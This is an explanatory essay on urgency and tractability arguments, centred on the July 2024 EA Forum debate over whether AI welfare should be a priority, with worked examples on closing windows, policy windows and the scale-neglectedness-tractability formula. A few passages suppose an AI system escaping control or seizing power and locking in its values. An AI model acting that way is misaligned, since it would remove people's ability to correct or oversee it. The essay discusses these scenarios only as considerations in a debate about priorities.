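# "We might only have this opportunity now": urgency, tractability and when to act

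## The argument and the exchange it comes from

An urgency argument is a case for acting now because the chance to act will soon shrink or vanish. People use it to ask for vaccines before an outbreak spreads, or for a treaty on a weapon before anyone has built it. It usually rests on the claims that something enormous is at stake and that after some date the same effort would achieve much less, or nothing. Some urgency arguments are good. A parent who sees a child step into the road does not stop to compare alternatives. Others, if accepted, would have people respond to every alarm. Telling the good ones from the bad is partly epistemology (what the evidence entitles us to believe) and partly decision theory (how to choose when we do not know what will happen).

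### The debate of July 2024

The wording examined here comes from a dispute among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money or a career does the most good. Their online forum held a debate week from 1 to 7 July 2024. In *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*, Toby Tremlett explained AI welfare as the capacity of digital minds to feel pleasure, pain and other states that matter morally, and set the motion "AI welfare should be an EA priority". He defined "priority" in a footnote as 5% of the community's unrestricted talent and 5% of its unrestricted funding, meaning talent and funding that people are free to move between causes. He also argued for urgency, writing that the best period for influencing how people treat digital minds might be short, with perhaps decades or less in which to argue against creating them at all.

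Over 558 people voted and 27 authors wrote posts, according to *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (Tremlett, 2024). Late on the last evening, a member called JWS published *Making AI Welfare an EA priority requires justifications that have not been given* (listed in EA Forum, *AI Welfare Debate Week*, 2024).

JWS began by turning the percentages into people and money. For talent JWS took the 8,983 lifetime members of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity; 5% of them is about 449. For money JWS took an estimate of $980.8 million for the movement's funding in 2023; 5% of that is about $49 million a year. The same estimate gave animal welfare about $54 million, so the motion would have lifted AI welfare nearly level with everything the movement spent on animals. JWS expected little new money to arrive, which meant that other causes would have to pay. At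 a rough $5,000 for each life that bednets save, JWS put the possible loss at up to 10,800 children's lives a year. (That figure fits $54 million. At the same price $49 million comes to about 9,800.)

JWS wanted strong reasons for a shift of this size, but found only claims that AI welfare may matter enormously, that the next decade may be a critical window, and that we may have decades or less. JWS replied that this may be so, but it may not.

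The reply that led to the disputed wording came from a commenter whom JWS addressed as Derek. He was almost certainly Derek Shiller, a philosophy researcher at Rethink Priorities. No other Derek appears among the week's authors, and the commenter mentioned his own contribution on lock-in (a state of affairs that is very hard to change once reached). That fits *The value of consciousness as a pivotal question* (Shiller, 2024), which discusses spreading values that persist and shape what our descendants build.

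Derek agreed that the 5% motion was hard to defend. He thought the field had neither the trained people nor the strategy to absorb $50 million a year, and that so much money could easily make things worse. But he rejected JWS's standard of proof. He argued that the chance that a problem is huge and that we can do something about it already counts in favour of making it a priority, and that preventing a harm is far better than repairing it. He wished that some groups had lobbied against intensive animal farming in the 1930s, or the 1880s. They might have failed, and their case might not have been clear at the time, but they might have got some terrible practices outlawed before farmers adopted them. "We might have that opportunity now with AI welfare," he wrote, adding that perhaps a small core group would be enough.

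JWS found this about as convincing as an imagined warning from 2008 that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might destroy the world by making a black hole when it switched on its new collider. The alarmist adds that nobody else is listening and "We might only have the opportunity to act now!" JWS wrote that this is "just not enough to be action-guiding", but admitted in the same comment that the comparison was unfair to strong advocates of AI safety and AI welfare.

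JWS's version was also a little unfair to Derek, because it turned a chance worth taking into a last chance. Derek had not written "only" or claimed that nobody else was listening. He did suggest that the opportunity might close, since he said that lobbying might become much harder once things had gone wrong and that people who started late might find themselves years behind.

The two disagreed less about what to do than the tone suggests. JWS was happy for someone to fund Jeff Sebo and Rob Long, two researchers already in the field, and had written in the post that the topic might well deserve more money and talent than it was getting. But JWS opposed moving 438 research assistants and $49 million from other causes to the two of them. Derek wanted a small core group. Most of their remaining disagreement was about the argument itself, and whether a string of "mights" gives anybody a reason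 to move resources.

Other members disputed the figures. One pointed out that many pledgers have retired, or earn money in order to give it away, so they could not take up research on AI welfare whatever the forum decided. This commenter used survey answers to estimate that about 1,300 people held jobs in effective altruist organisations, 5% of whom would be about 67 people. Counting everyone doing direct work raised the 5% figure to about 114. A commenter under Toby Tremlett's announcement took the motion to mean roughly $10 million by the end of 2025, and doubted that anyone could spend even that much well in the time. If $10 million is 5%, the whole pool is about $200 million, against the $980.8 million that JWS used. The word "unrestricted" probably explains much of the gap. The footnote also gave no timescale. JWS conceded having taken the most extreme reading, in which all the changes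 happen at once, and agreed that the motion could also mean a gradual rise, funded partly by outside money. Tremlett later called the post a "thoughtful critique of the debate's framing" and concluded that the next motion should be very specific.

These corrections matter to the argument because the larger the request, the stronger the reasons JWS could fairly demand. A request for 67 people and $10 million needs a weaker case than one for 449 people and $49 million, but it still needs some case, and the complaint about the "mights" applies to both.

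### The terms of the dispute

Both sides relied on terms that effective altruists use to compare causes. One example can illustrate all of them. The residents of a block of flats have a free Saturday and £1,000 in a shared fund.

- *Scale* is how much good would be done if the problem were solved. A leaking roof that ruins four flats has more of it than a squeaking gate.
- *Neglectedness* is how few resources already go to the problem. If six neighbours are on the phone to roofers and nobody has looked at the boiler, the boiler is the neglected one.
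- *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources solves. Twice as many buckets under the leak fix none of it, while twice as many hours spent looking for the cracked tile may fix the lot.
- *Expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance that the cellar holds £500 worth of spare slate is worth £5, before anyone counts the trouble of searching.
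- *Opportunity cost* is the good that the same resources would have done in their best other use. If the £1,000 goes on the roof, the residents may pay for it with a winter without heating.
- An argument is *action-guiding* if it gives enough reason to choose one available act over the others. "The roof might fall in" leaves the residents where they were. "The surveyor found rot in two beams, and a carpenter can prop them on Saturday for £300" tells them what to do.

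JWS accepted that AI welfare was neglected, and said that everyone did, but thought people had assumed its scale rather than argued for it. JWS's strongest objection was that tractability might be low enough to cancel out even an astronomical scale.

### The argument, premise by premise

Tremlett's announcement, Derek's comment and JWS's parody share most of a pattern. In its full form it looks like this:

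1. The stakes are vast.
2. Action now might affect them.
3. The chance to affect them will soon pass.
4. Others are not acting.
5. Therefore we should act now.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose that an auctioneer offers a sealed crate. It might contain a lost Vermeer, a bid might win it, bidding closes in five minutes, and nobody else in the room has raised a hand. All four premises hold, and a sensible person still has no idea whether to bid. That depends on how likely the Vermeer is, whether a bid she can afford would win, whether the crate will come up again next month, and what else she could do with the money. The urgency argument leaves the corresponding assumptions unstated:

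- The threat (or the opportunity) is credible.
- We know of an act that would help.
- Later effort cannot replace it.
- The act does more good than whatever it displaces.

Most of the July dispute was about these four, though the participants did not list them. On credibility, JWS granted that "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for machines that pass as persons, might be here soon, but saw no case for digital beings with real moral standing within a decade. Derek thought the evidence for such beings no worse in kind than the evidence behind other causes that effective altruists already fund, AI safety among them. Nobody, he said, had told a very clear story of how a misaligned AI would get loose and kill everyone, and preparatory research was worthwhile all the same. JWS replied that the missing story ought to lower our confidence in the danger: even the physicists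 who worried before the Trinity test of 1945 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had more concrete models to work with. (Another commenter disputed that the story was missing, and named detailed accounts by the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano.)

The weakest part of the case, as people made it that week, is the lack of a known action to take. Derek said we might be able to do something, and JWS wanted to know what. In the forum's *Discussion Thread* for the event, trammell, a strong supporter, called AI welfare work probably very important but admitted having almost no idea what the best interventions would be, or how much good they would do for the money. However, as one commenter said of the farming analogy, people are designing AI systems, which gives those who intervene early more to influence than a 1930s campaigner would have had.

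The claim that a chance will pass is easily confused with the claim that later effort cannot replace it. A chance can pass without much loss if people can put the matter right afterwards. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* took this view, expecting us to understand AI far better later on and to be able to fix most early mistakes. Another answered that experts take years to train and need to be there when the discussion starts. The post *Is AI welfare work puntable* gives a more specific reason for haste, which is that welfare measures could cost AI companies more as their systems grow more valuable.

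Another commenter addressed what acting would displace, remarking that nobody had attempted even a rough estimate of suffering prevented per dollar, with factory farming as the obvious comparison. The same commenter suspected that much of the disagreement was over whether the problem *could* be a priority or *should* be one. If a problem might be vast and we might be able to help, that is enough to show that it *could* be a priority and deserves to be taken seriously, but showing that it *should* be one requires the comparison.

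### "If p then q", and p

JWS made the logical complaint in a footnote. Suppose q is a course of action and p is the state of the world that would call for it. To establish q, one has to show both that p would justify q and that p is true. JWS thought the week's authors had mostly not shown that p is true.

In the collider case, everyone, including physicists, accepts the conditional "If switching on the machine will destroy the Earth, we should not switch it on." But it gives nobody a reason to leave the machine off without some reason to believe that switching it on will destroy the Earth, and repeating how bad that would be doesn't provide one. Of the four unstated premises, only credibility concerns p. The other three concern the conditional, which is less certain for AI welfare than for the collider. Someone could be certain that vast numbers of digital minds are coming and still doubt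 that spending 5% of a movement's money this year would make their lives any better.

Taken strictly, though, JWS's demand is too strong. People are right to insure houses that will probably never burn down, although none of them can show that p is the case. They have a probability based on the known rate of fires, a policy that pays out, and a premium they can afford. Under a fairer version of the demand, the advocate would have to give p a probability, say where it comes from, and show that it is high enough to justify this act despite its downsides. "It might happen" does not meet even that version, since it is true of nearly everything. JWS similarly pointed out that people can invoke precaution against almost any hypothetical danger.

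JWS had criticised a post for sorting the possibilities into a grid of four cases without asking which of them we are in. The post's defenders gave the best reply. They said that nobody can yet tell which case we are in, that failing to recognise real sentience would be a reckless mistake, and that this ignorance is the reason to pay for research. Their reply changes both p and q. Now p is "we do not know, and a great deal depends on the answer", which is much easier to establish than anything about the minds of future machines, and q is a research programme instead of a campaign. The conditional still needs support, because ignorance justifies paying for research only if the research has a decent chance of reducing it in time to be useful. JWS fully supported research but wanted to know how much of it to fund, and which other priorities it should come before.

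## What it means for a chance to influence something to close

A closing window is a period after which the same effort would achieve much less, or nothing. Anyone who says a window is closing is comparing what the same effort would achieve now and later. Suppose a village wants to keep a new road out of a wood. While the planning inspector is still hearing objections, £2,000 spent on an ecologist's report might raise the chance of saving the wood by ten percentage points. A month after the inspector has ruled, the same £2,000 might raise it by only one point, through an appeal. The window is closing because the gain falls from ten points to one. If the two figures were about equal, the villagers could take their time, however much they loved the wood. If the later figure were higher, perhaps because a sympathetic council takes office in May, they would have a reason to wait.

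The later figure is harder to estimate, and people who warn that a chance is closing often leave it out. It depends on how entrenched the problem has become by then, and on what people know and what tools they have.

### Five ways to lose a chance

The simplest case is an event with a set date, such as an election or the last day of a consultation. Effort can influence the outcome until that date but hardly at all afterwards, and anyone can look the date up.

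Lock-in can reduce the value of effort just as sharply, but people usually can't tell in advance when it will happen. A landowner who leaves a field to the town on condition that nobody ever builds on it binds future councils. Anyone who wanted different terms had to reach him before he signed, and may not have known he was about to sign.

Path dependence is milder, because early choices shape later ones without settling them for good. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway with its rails about seven feet apart, when most British lines used four feet eight and a half inches. Switching to the narrower track in 1835, before construction began, would have required only some redrawing. The company was still able to switch in 1892, but it was very expensive by then because the company had to relay the remaining wide lines and convert or scrap the trains that ran on them.

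Costs can also rise without any such early choice. A city that puts off buying land for a park may have to pay twice as much because it has grown.

Finally, attention fades. A meeting about the drains will fill the hall in the week after a flood, but a few months later only six people come. The drains are just as easy to mend, but fewer people are willing to pay for it. Of the five, this is the most likely to reverse on its own, since the next flood will bring people's attention back.

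In all five cases, the chance to start can close well before the chance to finish does. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and governments need it in ten, negotiators can wait at most two years before starting.

### Importance, nearness and irreversibility

People often infer that a window is closing from facts that do not show it, such as the importance of the issue. The death of the Sun matters a great deal to whoever is around at the time, but anything we could do about it this decade will be no harder to do in the next. A much less important chance, such as buying a concert ticket, may close within hours.

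How soon an event will happen is just as poor a guide to when the chance to influence it will close. Nobody can influence next month's eclipse. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in sixty years may be easiest to deflect soon, because a small push would have longer to change its path.

Of the three, irreversibility is the easiest to confuse with closing. It concerns whether people can undo an outcome, whereas closing concerns when effort to influence the outcome works best. A fire that destroys the only copy of a manuscript does permanent damage, but the library may be able to install sprinklers as cheaply next year as this year. Waiting still has a cost of delay, because the manuscript is exposed to another year's risk of fire, but the sprinklers will work just as well. The decision about Brunel's track, by contrast, was reversible but much cheaper to influence early.

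"The chance closes soon" also differs from "the chance is unusually good today". To support the claim that it closes soon, one compares today with the future. To support the claim that it is unusually good, one compares today with times in general, and a chance can be excellent now and stay excellent for fifty years. The post that defends early work on AI welfare, *Is AI welfare work puntable*, uses both ideas in one passage. Its author, Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, guesses that people spend 50 to 100 times less on AI welfare than on AI safety, so a little money could make a large difference. That makes the chance good. It gives no reason for hurry until he adds that the discussion will become more crowded, and that a field's first researchers do much to fix its methods and reputation. (Whether the present is an unusually influential time in history is a larger question, with a literature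 of its own.)

### Policy windows

Political scientists have studied the fading of attention closely, mostly through John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon asked why the US government takes up some problems and ignores others. His answer, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, is that three things happen more or less independently: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and politicians come to have a motive and an opportunity to adopt something. Major change needs all three to meet, and the short period when they can is called a policy window.

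Attention can jump to a problem after one disaster, but a workable proposal takes years of drafts, lunches and hearings, as others in the field trim it. It has to be technically feasible, affordable, and tolerable to specialists, the public and elected politicians. Most windows close before anyone can use them. Kingdon's successful advocates therefore write the solution before anyone asks for it, and "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

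A missing proposal is only one reason a window closes. Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, lists others in a summary of Kingdon: the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, or a key person leaves office. A window of this kind can open again, though the wait may be long. Kingdon compared it to the launch window of a space mission. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a description of this comparison, in which a crew that misses its launch has to wait until the planets line up again.

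So an open policy window is urgent mainly for people who already have a proposal ready. "Ministers are listening at last, so we must fund the research now" is usually a bad argument, because the results will arrive after ministers have stopped listening. The money might still be well spent preparing for the next window, but that takes years of steady work and is no reason to rush this month.

It is also hard to tell at the time whether a window is open. Cairney and Zahariadis say that significant policy change is difficult to predict, and they ask whether scholars can make Kingdon's metaphor precise enough to test. Cairney (2017) complains that most people who apply the framework do so superficially. A campaigner who says that a window is closing has much less evidence than a historian who identifies one after the law has passed.

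AI welfare has attracted attention faster than it has produced proposals. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that people at AI companies increasingly recognize the issue as legitimate, and that many experts think morally significant AI is a realistic possibility in the near future. Yet a strong supporter in the July debate had almost no idea what the best interventions would be. On Kingdon's account, this lack of proposals is a reason to fund the small core group that Derek wanted, so that some exist when politicians look for them, but it gives little support to spending $49 million a year.

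### Could AI welfare wait?

Kingdon's policy windows reopen after they close, but the case for acting quickly on AI welfare depends mostly on opportunities that might not. People who reject that case favour punting, which means leaving a task to later people who will be better placed to do it.

In a short forum post in early July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI strategy, argued that nobody should trade humanity's survival against near-term AI welfare. If humanity survives and sends self-replicating probes to other stars, he reckoned, its descendants could run far more than 10⁸⁰ computer operations, which might be worth far more than 10⁶⁰ happy human lives. He put the AI suffering of the near future at far less than 10²⁰ lives' worth, and very likely below 10¹⁰. He also thought today's treatment of AI systems was very unlikely to become locked in, because the causes of near-term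 suffering (training and running language models) have little to do with what might cause suffering on a cosmic scale. He expected plenty of time for research before anyone had to set the probes' goals. He concluded that ordinary AI safety work was the best way to help digital minds in the long run.

Near-term suffering is tiny beside the long-term future, about one part in 10⁴⁰. But by the same arithmetic, if early work on AI welfare improved the long-term future even very slightly, that would outweigh all the near-term suffering it prevented. The case for early work therefore depends on whether it can have that effect, and on how its chances compare with those of the safety work that would otherwise get the money. This means Stein-Perlman's argument depends on the claim that lock-in is very unlikely, which he later marked as the questionable step.

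He defended it by saying that a bad outcome would be "very weird", because whoever chose the future's values would have to be in a great rush, or else have ample time to consult superintelligent advisers and still choose wrongly. He admitted that he could not easily explain this intuition. Other members replied that rival powers racing to claim space would be in a rush by default, and that a ruler sure of his own vision would ask his advisers how to carry it out, not whether it was right. The point about the ruler is more troubling because it applies even when there is no rush, and many rulers have not wanted the good advice available to them.

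In April 2026 *Is AI welfare work puntable* set out a fuller version of the case for postponing this work before arguing against it. Questions about consciousness are hard, and any digital minds that exist soon will be few compared with those that may exist later. During or after an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself), machines could do the equivalent of millions of years of human research in months or years. On this view, people should first make AI safe, avoid takeover and avoid a bad lock-in, then let superhuman AI study welfare and act on what it finds. Delaney thinks this is fairly compelling if humanity goes through a "long reflection", longtermists' term for an extended period of working out what is valuable before committing to anything permanent. But he gives three reasons to doubt that later people will put things right.

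One is early lock-in, where an AI system or a small group of people might seize control and fix their values before any reflection takes place. He worries most about an AI that takes over with partly good values, picked up haphazardly in training. What its makers had written about AI welfare in its model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, could then matter enormously.

He also worries about the opposite, a future with no lock-in at all. If no one is ever in charge, many groups may send out colonising missions at different times, each with whatever values it started with. That starting mix of values would persist even though nobody had imposed it, because later people could not easily catch the missions or change their aims.

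Even if a long reflection happens, its conclusions might depend on where it began. People tend to correct factual errors eventually, but Delaney thinks values depend more on how people reach them. A civilisation that began by treating digital minds as tools might reason carefully for a thousand years and still treat them as tools.

He considers early lock-in and no lock-in both at least fairly likely. A wise reflection might reach good values from any starting point, and he concludes that this prospect makes near-term work a few times less valuable than it would otherwise be, rather than orders of magnitude less. For example, if there is a 75% chance that later people will get the answer right whatever we do, early work matters only in the remaining 25% of cases, so its expected value falls by a factor of four. To cut its value a thousandfold, we would have to be 99.9% sure that later people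 will get the answer right regardless.

That holds only if early work can do as much good in the bad futures as it would have done in the others, and Delaney acknowledges this difficulty. In one of his illustrations, a future with a good long reflection is worth 100 and the bad futures are worth 5. Making a bad future 1% better then gains 0.05, while moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 0.95, nineteen times as much. Money spent on bringing about the reflection would therefore do much more good, unless that task is far harder. Delaney answers that spreading through space without decent treatment of digital minds could be much worse than 5, even far below zero, as factory farming on a cosmic scale would be. Preventing it would then be worth a great deal. So the "few times" depends heavily on how bad the bad futures are.

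The discounts may also multiply. Delaney considers a separate argument that human minds copied onto computers would come to dominate and, being digital themselves, would look after other digital minds. He thinks this too changes the value of early work by only a factor of a few, since such copies might regard themselves as human and other AI systems as alien. But if each argument reduces that value by a factor of four, and the two are independent, together they reduce it by a factor of sixteen, which is more than an order of magnitude.

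Delaney's practical advice is more persuasive than his estimate. He would work on strategy, policy and building alliances now, and leave most of the hard technical and philosophical work until AI can help with it. Chances to act close for particular actions, so a single cause can include both urgent work and work that can wait. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because policy work needs specific proposals. Delaney grants that technical research helps people guess which policies to push for, and Kingdon would have insisted on having those proposals ready in advance.

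Stickiness also complicates the case for haste. Delaney argues for setting norms at AI companies now, while welfare measures are cheap and the companies fairly receptive. In a footnote, he concedes that norms might stick, and that people as uncertain as we are might entrench bad ones by mistake. The longer a choice will last, the more it matters both to make it early and to get it right. Someone who does not know which choice is best has a reason to learn quickly, and perhaps to keep options open, but not yet to push for a particular one.

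### Is the next decade critical?

One claim JWS complained about came from the philosopher Bradford Saad and the psychologist Lucius Caviola, who wrote during the debate week that the next decade may be a critical window. They had in mind a "digital minds takeoff", the change from a world without digital minds that can fare well or badly to one where such minds have a large combined capacity for welfare.

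Several of their reasons appeal to path dependence. Governments have made few decisions about digital minds, and the first ones may become entrenched. A handful of companies may soon choose designs and training goals that later systems inherit. Other reasons suggest that acting will get harder. The subject is not yet party-political, and people do not yet have much to lose by treating AI systems well. They also point out that caution in developing AI currently serves both human safety and AI welfare. If engineers solve safety, campaigners for AI welfare will lose the support of people who want caution for safety's sake. Their observation that nobody has a plan shows how neglected the problem is today, but by itself it gives no reason to think that planning will be harder in 2035.

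They offered these as reasons for thinking that we *may* be in a critical window, and said they had not tried to make rigorous quantitative predictions about takeoffs. The reasons describe plausible mechanisms but include very little evidence of how fast any of them works. The most specific evidence about timing is the rapid development of AI, which bears on when digital minds might arrive but does not show when people will lose the power to influence how those minds are treated. Saad and Caviola also expected conditions to improve as humanity learns more about AI and governs it better, which counts against the idea that the window is closing. However, they worried that growing danger from AI could turn people against digital minds.

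Since then, legislators in several US states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood or to declare them non-conscious. These bills support the prediction that governments would soon begin to make choices. They are weaker support for the prediction that the choices will last, because a later legislature can repeal a statute. Showing that the chance to influence these choices was closing would take further evidence, such as courts and companies building on the first laws until they became hard to repeal.

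### Evidence that a window is closing

To show that a window is closing, an advocate has to name the mechanism, give a date or a rate, and explain why later actors could not reopen it. The village can do all three. The inspector's ruling closes the matter, the notice on the gatepost gives the date, and the courts will hear an appeal only on narrow grounds.

The chance to influence the probes' values closes at launch, because the probes carry those values with them. Nobody has a date for this. On whether the chance could reopen, Stein-Perlman remarked that slightly faster probes, launched a few years later, could overtake the ones sent in a hurry. Another member answered that engineers will probably reach the practical limit, just short of the speed of light, before philosophers work out what the probes should be for, and that after that no later probe could overtake an earlier one. The disagreement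 is at least about a definite question, whether the engineering or the philosophy will be finished first, but it is hard to see what anyone could observe this decade that would settle it.

The claim about rising costs at AI companies is less dramatic and much easier to check. Delaney suggests small measures such as letting AI systems leave a conversation. A company that adopted one could publish its yearly cost in lost business and engineers' time. If the cost rose steadily for a few years, advocates of haste could estimate how fast the chance is closing, while a flat cost would suggest that this chance is not closing.

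## Tractability and what counts as evidence for it

A rising yearly cost would not show whether leaving a conversation benefits an AI system. If it doesn't, companies can pass up the opportunity. Anyone who argues that companies should act before the opportunity ends therefore also has to show that acting would achieve something.

### The three-factor formula

Tractability is one of three factors that multiply together to give the good done by an extra unit of resources, such as a pound or a year of somebody's work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers charity, splits it up like this:

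> good done per extra £ = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra £)

The three bracketed terms are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once above the line and once below it. This leaves good done per extra pound.

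Suppose a town spends £40,000 on gritting, and falls on icy pavements injure 200 people there each winter. Preventing 1% of the falls would spare two people. The council's engineer thinks that spending 10% more would prevent 3% of them, or 0.3% for each extra 1% spent. An extra £1,000 raises the budget by 2.5%, so it would prevent 2 × 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.5 injuries. If the town already spent £400,000, the same £1,000 would raise the budget by only 0.25% and, with the other factors unchanged, would prevent 0.15 injuries.

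Tractability and neglectedness together give the share of the problem that £1,000 would solve, here 0.75%. For a problem that can't be partly solved, this is the increase in the chance of solving it. This is the *effect of acting now*, and someone who knows it doesn't need to consider neglectedness separately. People often call a problem tractable when they mean that a little money would achieve a lot. If they then add a bonus for neglectedness, they count the same advantage twice.

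80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast. The town can count its injuries and read its accounts, but the 3% is the engineer's guess. 80,000 Hours scored tractability qualitatively until 2017, when it switched to estimating the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. That share might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow.

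### Four meanings of "no evidence"

People say there is no evidence of tractability for several different reasons. Sometimes they mean that they have good evidence a problem is intractable. For example, nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and a funder who understands why can turn down the next design without studying it. Only a discovery that undermined the reason for giving up would justify looking again.

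In other cases nobody has tried, and the lack of results tells us very little. The usual response is to pay for a cheap test. 80,000 Hours notes that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. But neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists expect it to be very hard. A newcomer to an empty field should find out whether others overlooked it or tried it and left.

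A third possibility is that people have tried and the results are unclear. Suppose two schools adopt a reading scheme, and scores rise in one and fall in the other. Adding a third school on the same terms would probably not do much to settle whether the scheme works. The organisers need a larger trial or a better test, and should decide beforehand what result would make them stop.

A failure should lower our hopes less when people still have other things to try. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, and a reader of his post on tractability discussed an imaginary school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. Kwa thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%, since the pupil might find a trick. The reader thought it could be lower if the pupil had used every method he knew and couldn't learn new ones.

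Finally, a problem may be tractable even though no organisation is ready to use more money to work on it. Another of Kwa's readers had studied adaptation to extreme heat for a prize competition and ruled it out as an area for donations because they found no organisation to give the money to. A problem like this calls for training people and starting organisations, with larger grants once they can use them. Offering £10 million at the outset would not help much, and neither would abandoning the problem.

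In July 2024, AI welfare work was mostly untested, and Derek admitted that it could not have absorbed $50 million a year. One commenter on JWS's post outlined a gradual version of the 5% motion that took both limits into account. Spending would begin at $5 million to $10 million, with about 45 people at work by mid-2025, and would grow only while good options remained. JWS could reasonably ask what even this would displace, but offered only doubts about tractability, not the evidence needed to rule out all such work as intractable.

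### From a mechanism to a measured effect

Evidence that an action will work varies in strength. Suppose someone proposes gritting the pavements around a town's station, something the council has never done.

The weakest useful evidence is a causal mechanism. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so a salted pavement is more likely to be wet than icy. This shows that salting pavements could prevent injuries but not how many, since most of the injured may have slipped on the station steps.

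A precedent is better evidence of tractability. If the next town gritted its station approach and fewer people fell, that suggests every step from sending out the lorry to preventing falls has worked at least once, although a mild winter may also explain the result.

Tractability also requires someone who is able and willing to act. A highways officer who has the budget and the lorries, and agrees to send them out, removes the doubt about whether the roads will be gritted. A campaigner who has an excellent mechanism but no such officer has a much weaker case.

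A pilot with feedback runs the whole plan on a small scale. The council grits two streets for a month and rings the hospital every Monday. It may learn that the gritting lorry arrives after the commuters, and send it earlier.

The strongest evidence of tractability is a measured effect. If the council draws lots to decide which streets to grit, for example, and then compares falls on those streets with falls on the rest, it gets a number for the formula that does not depend on the engineer's guess.

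The grades are ordered by how much people still have to take on trust, but they do not always build on one another. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. The officer's willingness is evidence that the council will adopt the plan, but not that the plan prevents falls. When 80,000 Hours judges solvability, it looks for a similar mixture of methods with rigorous evidence behind them, unproven methods that somebody could test cheaply, and theoretical arguments such as a good record in a related area. It starts by assuming that a method is not very effective and revises this according to the strength of the evidence.

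The measured effect also has to be on the right outcome. If the council counts tonnes of salt, it will find that buying lorries has a large effect, but it won't learn whether they reduce injuries.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

People who have none of this evidence sometimes rely on a general argument that tractability can't vary very much. Kwa gives the best-known version, in reply to people who accept that one cause is 300 times larger than another but suppose it might also be 100 times less tractable, which would remove most of the advantage. He thinks a 100-fold difference in tractability is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

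Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. He also assumes logarithmic returns, so each further doubling solves about the same share in expectation. A problem ten times less tractable would then need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa finds this implausibly slow for most problems that have a solution at all. He thinks that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have far better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. At the other extreme, a single doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and people rarely find such a problem that is also large and neglected. So most problems worth considering lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction,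 a hundredfold range in all, compared with the ten-thousandfold range that 80,000 Hours' scoring table allows.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, found a mathematical reason why tractability might vary less than the other factors. In his model of research problems of unknown difficulty, tractability is roughly *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the amount spent so far, *y* is some larger total, *p* is the chance of success by the time spending reaches *y*, and ln is the natural logarithm.

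His example is nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time spending reaches a hundred times today's total. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so an extra dollar does (1,000 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ 4.6), or about $22, of good. If the even chance came only after a ten-thousandfold increase, the logarithm would be 9.2 and the answer about $11, so misjudging the difficulty by a factor of a hundred only halves the result.

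But the logarithm does not reduce the effect of errors in *p*. If the chance of success were one in a thousand instead of one in two, the same dollar would do about four cents' worth of good. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about perpetual motion, where a tiny *p* leaves almost no tractability. He adds a separate correction for problems that are necessarily hard and that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars, which can also leave almost no tractability. So the argument for a narrow range applies to problems that might be easy or might be very hard, but not to problems that may be impossible or out of reach for now.

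Kwa's argument also depends on returns being logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt offers some support for this, noting that the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while the resources devoted to finding them grew exponentially. He expects the pattern to break down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower. One of Kwa's readers gave an example of lower early returns. At the start of the COVID pandemic, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably raised the chance of a vaccine for billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. In a field as young as AI welfare, returns could therefore be higher or lower than the assumption implies.

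Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be unsolvable even in theory and problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity "because we do not have an attack".

Some of his readers raised the further difficulty that effort may backfire. An intervention that changes the numbers of wild animals has such complex effects that it is hard to say whether it helps them on balance. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a problem has a 55% chance of solving 1% of it and a 45% chance of making it 1% worse. The expected gain is 0.1%, a tenth of what it would be if the effort were certain to help. If each chance were 50%, the expected gain would be zero. The argument from logarithmic returns does not rule this out, because it assumes that more effort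 means more progress.

### Does low tractability cancel astronomical scale?

If Kwa's range held for AI welfare, JWS's objection that low tractability might cancel out an astronomical scale would fail. Stein-Perlman suggests that the long-term future might be worth more than 10⁶⁰ happy lives, and dividing that by a hundred would make no practical difference.

Whether the range holds depends on how one defines the problem. Lizka's *ITN 201*, a guide to mistakes in rough estimates, shows how to exploit a loose definition. Suppose a plan would vaccinate 100 people, and the problem is then redefined to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone where nobody can reach them. The scale rises about a thousandfold. Hardly anyone is working on the new group, so the problem looks as neglected as before, and by Kwa's rule tractability falls at most a hundredfold. The plan now looks at least ten times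 better, although the money will vaccinate the same 100 people. Lizka calls this the "cause-stuffing pump" and thinks people often do it by accident when they compare a narrow problem with a vast, vague one.

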